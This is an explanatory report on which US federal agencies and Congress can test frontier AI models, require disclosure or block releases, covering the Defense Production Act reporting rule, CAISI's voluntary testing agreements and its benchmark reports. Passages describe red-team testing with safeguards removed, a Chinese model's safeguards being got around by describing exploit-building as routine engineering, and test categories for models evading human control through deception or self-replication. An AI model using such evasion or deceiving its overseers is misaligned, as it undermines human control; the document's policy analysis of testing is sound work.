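# Who can test frontier AI models and require disclosure in the United States: federal agencies and Congress

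## Testing, disclosure and blocking: the powers at issue and the bodies involved

As of December 2026, no federal statute gives an agency a general power to require tests of a frontier AI model before its release. Federal evaluators do test these models, but usually only because the developer has agreed. The government does have compulsory powers in related areas. It can control exports, demand some kinds of records, regulate AI in medical devices and set terms for the systems it buys. Much of the debate in Washington during 2026 has been about how far officials can stretch those powers to cover the models themselves.

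As of June 2025, Congress had enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. The service counted hundreds of bills since 2017 that contained the term. Fewer than 30 had become law, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense authorization acts. A year later, the service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed a federal requirement for pre-release testing among the options Congress might consider. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Hashim, Irwin and Ford on December 4, 2026, describes three proposals, none of which Congress has passed, for a regulator that could block dangerous models.

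People who want binding rules and commentators who prefer a voluntary system largely agree that the government can compel little, though the first group has an obvious reason to stress this. A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Senate leaders in September that the companies' transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued for voluntary testing partly because they thought the president probably could not make it mandatory.

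### Frontier models and pre-deployment testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. The Center for American Progress uses nearly the same definition in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and notes that the benchmark moves as models improve. The think tank names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American developers with a clear lead. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as developers of frontier models, along with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

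The frontier is hard to use as a legal category because it keeps moving, and a developer needs to know in advance whether a rule applies to it. Lawmakers have looked for criteria that are easier to check. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used thresholds of computing power and cost. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency instead designates "covered frontier models" according to their cyber capabilities, so a model can be at the frontier without being covered by the order.

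Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. To test capabilities, testers give the model tasks that could cause harm if misused. Ball and Frazier cite a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that Anthropic's Mythos model could run a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people about 20 hours. To test safeguards, testers try to get the model to do things its developer has trained it to refuse. They may need a version that is never released to the public, with some protections switched off. This is one reason why reading a company's own test report is a poor substitute for access to the model.

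The word "release" can also refer to different stages. A developer may use a model inside the company for months, then give it to a few partners, and only later sell it to everyone. A rule that starts at public sale would miss the first two stages. For this reason, the SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals before Congress, would require tests before both internal and external deployment, as Hashim and colleagues note.

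The main federal tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 every major American frontier developer was taking part in its evaluations, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Testing therefore happens despite the gap in the law, but a developer can set conditions on it or stop taking part.

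### Four powers that the debate tends to merge

The weakest power is the power to request. For most drugs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot order a recall. It asks the manufacturer to withdraw a contaminated batch, and manufacturers nearly always comply because the agency can go to court to seize the product. Voluntary AI testing also relies on requests. The Congressional Research Service said such an arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined, officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

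Ball and Frazier are more optimistic because they think a developer has good reasons to agree. No company wants to explain why it skipped a federal test shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, and a working voluntary system may prevent a mandatory one. But the government's other powers over a company also put pressure on it to agree. This pressure is the basis for the charge of de facto licensing, which means that the government controls releases as if it issued licenses, although no statute creates a licensing system. The Center for American Progress makes this charge, arguing that the Commerce Department's export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 implicitly threatened every other developer.

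Disclosure authority goes further because it lets the government require a company to report facts. A company with publicly traded shares must file audited accounts each year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and must report certain major events, such as the departure of its chief executive, within four business days. Those filings are public, but a disclosure rule can also require reports to officials alone. For AI, the closest existing power is section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the president may collect information from industry for national defense. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to demand reports from AI developers. Any such power yields only what the company already knows or what the rule requires it to find out. For example, an order to hand over existing test results will reveal nothing about a dangerous capability if nobody has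 tested the model for it.

Testing authority lets officials examine a product themselves. A manufacturer that wants the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve an aircraft design must let the agency inspect the aircraft and carry out the flight and ground tests it considers necessary. No agency has a comparable right to inspect and test a frontier model. The Defense Production Act allows inspection of a company's books, records and property, but according to Ball and Frazier, the usual purpose of that power is to find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that forcing a developer to hand over a model does not fit neatly within any part of the act.

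Blocking authority is the power to stop, delay or restrict a product, whether before it is sold or long afterwards. No company may sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. In March 2019, after two crashes, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, which airlines had been flying for almost two years. Federal officials have no such general power over AI models, but export controls can have a similar effect on a company with foreign customers or staff.

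Drug approval combines the last three powers, since the manufacturer must submit its data, admit inspectors and wait for permission. People who speak of licensing AI usually mean a similar combination, but Congress could grant any of the powers without the others. An agency that could test models but not block them would have only its findings and perhaps the right to publish them. If it could block models but had no power to test them, it might have to rely on a developer's own account or on rumor. Federal power over frontier models in 2026 is closer to the second case, because the export rules give officials some means of restricting a model but no right to examine it first.

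### Statutes, executive orders and old laws

Federal agencies get their powers from statutes passed by Congress. The president can use an executive order to tell agencies how to use those powers, but an order can impose a duty on a private company only if a statute already allows it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from AI developers under authority that the administration claimed from the Defense Production Act. Executive orders are also easier to undo than statutes, which take a vote of Congress to repeal. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

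Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers can give the government early access to their models. The president named no particular statute as its basis. The section on frontier models expressly does not authorize a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Agencies must carry out the order within existing law and available funds, and nobody can sue to enforce it.

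That disclaimer applies only to what the section on frontier models authorizes, and the order elsewhere preserves any authority that agencies hold under other laws. When the Commerce Department turned to export controls ten days after the signing, the Center for American Progress called the administration's conduct a stark contradiction of the order. This criticism seems fair as a complaint about policy but is weaker as a legal point, because the department's export powers do not come from the order.

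The major questions doctrine would make it hard for a president to find the missing power in an older statute. Under this doctrine, courts expect Congress to have clearly authorized any agency power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency set emission limits designed to shift electricity generation away from coal. An agency that claimed that a 1950 law let it license AI would face the same objection.

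Lawyers who have looked for such a power mostly doubt that it exists, though they disagree about how much existing laws can do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from July 2024, concludes that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced chips and models. It rates several authorities as promising for parts of the job, among them the Defense Production Act, export controls, conditions on federal funding and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict transactions during a declared emergency. Ball and Frazier quickly dismiss the emergency powers act and think courts would reject such a stretched reading of it. They are also less optimistic about the Defense Production Act, whose information-gathering provisions they regard as an aid to running the rest of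 the act. They differ partly because the institute deliberately looked for anything that might contribute to oversight, while Ball and Frazier wanted to know whether the president could make a developer submit a model for vetting.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay sharply critical of the administration, agrees with them on the central point, that a permit system without a plausible statutory basis would quickly fail in court. It also warns that a voluntary scheme lets the White House and a few large developers control access to new models without the procedures that normally accompany regulation.

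Older laws apply to AI in particular uses. For example, the FDA regulates some AI health applications as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A bipartisan House task force endorsed this sector-by-sector approach in December 2024, and opponents of new AI laws often argue that existing statutes can handle the risks. The approach suits products with a stated purpose, but a frontier model has no single purpose before release, and the same system may later draft contracts, read scans and search software for flaws. Each regulator can oversee the model's use in its own sector, usually after that use has begun, but none is responsible for examining the model as a whole.

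The government can also set terms as a customer. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. An agency can require testing in a contract, though a developer can decline the contract.

### The bodies involved

Responsibility for frontier models is spread over several departments, most of which Congress created for other purposes.

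| Body | What it is for | Its hold over a private AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Develops measurement methods and technical standards | Little of its own; companies generally adopt its standards by choice |
| CAISI, within NIST | Evaluates AI models and manages testing agreements with developers | Whatever the developer agrees to |
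| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | Controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses | Can require an export license; has also used the Defense Production Act to survey industries |
| National Security Agency (NSA), Defense Department | Gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect national security systems | No general regulatory power over commercial software |
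| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure | Mostly advice and assistance; its binding operational directives apply to federal agencies |
| Treasury Department | Manages federal finances, administers sanctions and works on the security of the financial sector | Sanctions and financial rules; no general power over model releases |
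| Energy Department | Runs the national laboratories and maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile | No general power; it can supply expertise and secure computing for tests |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Protects consumers from unfair or deceptive practices and enforces antitrust law | Can demand documents and bring cases, usually after the conduct in question |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Protects investors and oversees securities markets | Can require issuers of securities to disclose facts that matter to investors |
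| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies | None |
| Committees of Congress | Prepare legislation and oversee the executive branch | Can subpoena documents and testimony, within each committee's jurisdiction |

CAISI has the most direct experience testing models but one of the weakest legal positions. Its duties, including the voluntary agreements, are not in any statute, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so a later administration could drop them without Congress's approval. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not necessarily give it a right to demand a model. Transformer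 also doubts that more money alone would give the center the authority its job requires.

CISA mainly has the power to help. If CAISI's tests showed that a new model could endanger critical infrastructure, the director of CISA could consider whether a significant cyber incident was likely to occur imminently. Ball and Frazier think the wide release of a model with strong hacking abilities could well qualify. The director could then use a federal response fund to pay for vulnerability assessments and network protection for public bodies and companies, but the developer would remain free to release the model.

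BIS can do more to stop a company than any other body in the table, but only where there is an export. Under the bureau's rules, as the Institute for Law & AI describes them, a company can "export" software without shipping it abroad, by showing it to a foreign national inside the United States or by posting non-public data on the internet. The bureau keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items, and it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which notifies it that a named export now needs a license. Some controls depend on how an item will be used, whether or not it is on the list. Analysts at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, note that for more than 30 years the rules have barred anyone from exporting American software or technology if they know it would support the making or use of missiles or of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The rules generally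 do not cover software that a developer has published for anyone to use and pass on. This large exception makes them a much better tool against a closed commercial model than against one that is already free to download.

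## The reporting rule of 2023 to 2025 under the Defense Production Act

BIS also ran the only federal attempt so far to make frontier developers as a class report on their models. The attempt began with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 and relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed to help the government manage industry during the Korean War. In just under 15 months, the bureau carried out one mandatory survey and proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order.

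### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that had a wide range of uses, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

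These companies had to report to the government on an ongoing basis. They had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy) and how they secured the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what they had done about those flaws.

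The other duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. Officials could have learned from these reports who had the means to train a frontier model, even before that model existed.

### The compute thresholds

A developer cannot know before training whether a model will be good at designing weapons, so the definition alone made it hard to tell who had to report. The order set technical thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training for most models and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A computing cluster met the threshold if its machines were in a single data center, had network links faster than 100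 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

Engineers commonly estimate training compute with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads in training. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four operations more. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

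6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

This is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under it, so a company near the threshold could have avoided reporting by using about 6% less data. The counting convention matters even more. BIS later specified that a multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations. If it counted as one, the larger model's total would be only 5.1 × 10^25.

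The cluster threshold fits the model threshold fairly well, because the order in effect covered clusters that could produce a reportable model in about a month. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach 10^26 operations at full speed. Real training is well below the maximum speed, and at 40% of it, training would take about 29 days.

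The reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of models. In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it wrote that the order's minimum was above "all or virtually all models in use".

Compute is a practical trigger because a developer has to plan for it in advance and officials can compare a company's figure with the chips it owns. But it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. A developer with a more efficient training method could reach the same dangerous capability below the threshold, while cheaper chips would bring more companies above it. To address this, the order had the Commerce Department update the thresholds regularly. The threshold was lower for biological models, presumably because a small specialized model may be dangerous even if it uses little compute.

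### From one survey to a proposed quarterly rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Test results from two developers might therefore not have been comparable.

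Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Section 4.2 let officials require disclosure, but a company that reported alarming results could still release the model.

The answers remain confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much BIS learned. The bureau set out its plan for a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published that September. The proposed procedure was as follows:

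1. Four times a year, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months.
2. BIS would send questions on the subjects in the order, and could add others. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to reply to requests for clarification, unless BIS extended the time.
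4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

The six-month forecast was probably the most useful part of the rule, because officials would often have heard about a large training run before it started. The burden looked modest, since BIS expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. The rule would have covered anyone located in the United States, as well as American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches.

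The bureau also raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data center. That condition would have let a company avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two sites. The bureau would cover models trained mainly on biological data in a separate survey.

The public could comment until October 11, 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service identifies the rescinding order as Executive Order 14148. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule since then or formally withdrawn the proposal, but in practice the proposal lapsed with Biden's order, which it was meant to implement. The quarterly reporting requirement never took effect, and the January 2024 survey is the only compulsory collection that BIS is known to have completed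 under section 4.2.

### How far section 705 reaches

The survey and the proposed rule both relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president obtain information from any person, require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect records, premises or property, as far as is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which has passed it to BIS.

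Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance. Officials may not publish information a company has asked them to keep confidential unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense.

In its Federal Register notice, BIS argued for a broad reading of section 705. It said that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building such models and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defense work. BIS added that foreign adversaries or terrorists might also use the models, so officials needed to know about dangerous capabilities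 to decide whether to invest in countermeasures.

The first part of this argument is close to the bureau's ordinary work, since its industrial surveys usually cover employment, supply chains, production and research. The last part is weaker, because a test showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon is evidence of a threat, and only indirectly of what American industry can supply. But the act defines national defense broadly, including homeland security and, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes, the protection of critical infrastructure. A question about a model's hacking ability fits that definition better than one about whether the model can copy itself.

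Critics' first objection concerns the purpose of the act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, pointed out that the order drew its authority from a "Cold War–era law". Ball and Frazier contrast Title VII with the act's two main operative parts. Title I lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other orders, and Title III lets him finance the production of critical goods. They call Title VII a "potpourri" of supporting provisions and think its information power is meant for supply-chain inquiries. They also doubt that the president has a clear basis for using the act on an AI model with little direct connection to a specific defense effort.

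Section 705 gives the critics some support, because the information has to serve the enforcement or administration of the act. But the sentence added in 2003 makes the narrowest reading hard to defend, since it authorizes industry studies without requiring a contract or subsidy to follow. Biden's order did not lead to a court ruling on the question. BIS probably had a reasonable case for asking who was training large models and how they protected them, and a weaker one for demanding every result about dangerous capabilities.

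The two sides were also partly arguing about different powers. Ball and Frazier are mainly concerned with forcing a company to give the government its model, which BIS never tried to do. They write that Biden used the act to require testing, and the Mercatus Center also refers to testing requirements, but the text of section 4.2 required reporting. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to submit the results of any tests it "has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, but it did not have to run new ones. After NIST issued its guidance, companies would have reported results from tests based on it, but section 4.2 gave federal testers no right to run the model themselves. Federal testers relied on developers' voluntary agreements with the new AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, for that access.

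A future administration might try to base testing authority on the power to inspect "property", arguing that model weights are property and that running a model is a way of inspecting it. This would stretch the provision considerably, because it lists property alongside books, records and premises. Examining a company's records or visiting its data center is also much less intrusive than spending weeks trying to make its model help with a cyberattack.

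### Whether a president could use the power again

As of December 5, 2026, a president could probably use section 705 to demand reports again. Rescinding Biden's order did not change the statute, and the older order that delegates the power to the Commerce Department does not depend on Biden's. The 2024 survey shows that BIS can act in less than three months and without first completing a rule. A permanent duty to report every quarter would probably need a new rulemaking.

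Under section 705, officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. Developers could resist by arguing that CAISI's voluntary evaluations already supply the data BIS wants. That argument would be weaker for subjects CAISI does not test, such as a company's training plans for the next six months.

The larger problem is that most of the act is temporary. Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but let them lapse in October and November 2025. Two later extensions carried them to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft for the stopgap spending law, would move that date to December 11. President Trump signed the law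 on September 2, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law's funding also ends on December 11. If the final text kept the committee's wording, the temporary provisions will expire in six days unless Congress extends them again.

It is unclear whether the power to demand information would survive a lapse in the act. Section 705 preserves that power for two years after the act ceases to be in effect. But a note beneath the section in the U.S. Code refers to the act's general expiry clause, and the Congressional Research Service does not list section 705 among the provisions exempt from that clause. A company that received a demand during a lapse would have grounds to challenge it, or at least to delay complying.

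A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would raise the maximum fine to $100,000 for refusing to provide information and bar the president from collecting sensitive personal data under the act's information-gathering power. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, within the interagency committee that coordinates use of the act. None of these changes would settle whether BIS may demand a developer's red-team results as part of an industry study.

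## The Commerce Department's testing center and its voluntary agreements

Unlike BIS, which could make developers answer questions but never ran their models, CAISI tests unreleased models. It cannot make anyone supply them.

### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an AI safety summit in Britain, and placed it inside NIST. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024, and its initial budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial online reference page. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes the president's preferred term for AI.

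The 2025 change gave the center a narrower view of risk and a larger role in competition with China. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compare American systems with foreign ones, look for backdoors in adversaries' models, and oppose foreign regulations that burden American technology. These duties could conflict, because an office that promotes American AI abroad may be reluctant to announce that an American model failed a test. The center's daily work seems to have changed less than its mandate. Two people familiar with the work told Transformer in July 2026 that testing and research were continuing as they had under Biden.

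### What NIST's statutes allow

No statute mentions CAISI, so the center relies on powers that Congress gave to NIST. NIST's founding law, passed in 1901 and amended many times since, lets the agency carry out research, develop measurement methods and make research agreements with companies. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, also requires NIST to support voluntary standards for trustworthy AI and maintain a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

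NIST's general powers are enough for what CAISI does now. CAISI can test models as part of NIST's measurement research and use research agreements to arrange for developers to provide them. But these powers do not let it compel a developer that refuses. CAISI cannot subpoena documents or witnesses, issue rules that bind a developer, or delay a release, however alarming its test results. It can warn the developer and other agencies, but according to Transformer, nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen. BIS, which answers to the same cabinet secretary, might then turn to export controls, but that would be a separate decision under a different law.

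Congress has given NIST compulsory powers to investigate building failures. The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center, lets NIST investigators enter the site of a building disaster and subpoena evidence. The act does not extend to AI models, but it suggests that a measurement agency can be suited to some compulsory roles. A similar power over AI might make companies more guarded in their other dealings with NIST, most of which depend on goodwill. One House bill would put CAISI into law largely as it is, while other bills would create a body with regulatory powers.

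### What the agreements provide

In August 2024, the institute announced its first agreements, which gave it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

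An evaluation under these agreements starts when the developer gives CAISI access to a model. Developers often provide a version with safeguards reduced or removed. A model's refusal to discuss nerve agents shows little about the information it could give a criminal who gets around its safeguards.

A model with "reduced" safeguards can still have substantial protections. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, includes scores for several American models for comparison. CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with system-level safeguards off, such as separate filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It left on model-level safeguards, which are the refusals trained into the model itself. The American scores may therefore understate what an attacker could do with stolen weights, since the attacker could retrain the model to stop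 refusing.

CAISI's staff then run the tests, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which is useful when the questions or correct answers would help someone build a weapon. But under its mandate, CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, and Executive Order 14409 gave classified cyber benchmarking to other agencies, with NIST in a consulting role.

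Experts from across the government give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the institute set up in November 2024 and CAISI still convenes. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the members come from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. It describes TRAINS as a new group that will evaluate the models itself, while NIST describes it as an existing group of specialists who advise on evaluations that CAISI organizes.

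The developer receives findings so that it can improve the product, and officials in other agencies learn what the model can do. The administration has not disclosed the terms, so it is unclear exactly who sees which results. Transformer reported that later in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website that described the three new agreements.

NIST's announcement does not mention withdrawal either, but a company can almost certainly withdraw from its agreement. Even if the agreement requires notice, NIST has no power to order the company to hand over its next model, and breaking a promise to do so would lead at most to a contract dispute. The threat of export controls, which the Commerce Department also administers, is a stronger deterrent.

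*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* objects to government testing in principle, arguing that the market is better placed to develop standard tests, that compulsory testing would slow American companies, and that incumbents could use it against open-source competitors. The objection about delay has little force against CAISI, which cannot hold up a release, but it would matter if Congress made testing a condition of sale. The government and the market already share the work of developing tests. CAISI borrows many of its benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from companies and universities. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark that helps agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, in October 2026.

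### Nuclear risks and the Energy Department

The list of risks in CAISI's mandate omits nuclear weapons, probably because of the rules on nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government. To test whether a model can help design a nuclear bomb, testers must know the right answers and have a place where they can lawfully write them down. The Energy Department has people with that knowledge and facilities for such work at its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and at weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos.

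A national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024 directed the AI Safety Institute to lead voluntary unclassified testing and the NNSA to develop classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic had already let the NNSA test its models. In August 2025 the company announced a filter, developed with the agency, that distinguished worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. This shows that a classified evaluation can lead to a practical safeguard without public release of the questions. But this cooperation was also voluntary, and if a developer had declined, the NNSA could have tested only the public versions of its models.

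The department's resources have made it a candidate to take over CAISI. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the center there, or to the State or Defense departments, according to Transformer. They worry that Commerce's main purpose, economic growth, may conflict with safety testing.

### What a government test produces

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, is a good example of its published work. DeepSeek released the weights for anyone to download, so CAISI needed no agreement to test the model. In April 2026, CAISI ran it on servers it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first reproduced one of the company's reported scores to check that the setup worked (CAISI, 2026).

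The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five subjects. CAISI committed to the set in advance, so it could not drop tests whose results it disliked. Two were "held-out" tests, whose questions are not public. A public test's questions may be in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly measures memory.

| Benchmark | Task | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
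| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
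| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall rating | All five subjects | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

To get the overall rating, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

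p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI found the values that best fit all the results, giving each subject equal weight, and converted abilities to a scale on which 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, so its odds of success are about 13 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

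CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, an OpenAI model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. In the table, the models score close together on the public science and mathematics tests, where the best ones have little room left to improve, and far apart on the two held-out tests and the hacking challenges. This pattern may explain the difference and supports CAISI's reading, although the lag is less certain than the narrow margins of error imply. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI used only one benchmark each for cyber and abstract reasoning, and it estimated the hacking score from a subset of the challenges. Outsiders also cannot rerun PortBench.

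DeepSeek's best result was on cost. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Officials concerned about which models foreign companies will buy may care about cost as much as the lag.

The July assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also tested safeguards. Without a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals), GLM-5.2 rejected most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known software flaws. A safeguard that responds to malicious wording will not stop an attacker who describes the work as routine engineering. CAISI (2026) also cautioned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around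 its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

### Money, staff and directors

CAISI does this work with very little money. It receives $10 million a year, the Associated Press reported in November (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). That equals the institute's initial budget in 2024, before it had signed any of the five agreements. Transformer estimates about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

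The Associated Press put the British AI Security Institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, and Transformer put it at almost six times. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, so they differ because of how the loan to CAISI was counted. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. CAISI does have respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

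As evidence of the gap, Transformer pointed out that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies decide what to include and CAISI may have shared its findings only with officials.

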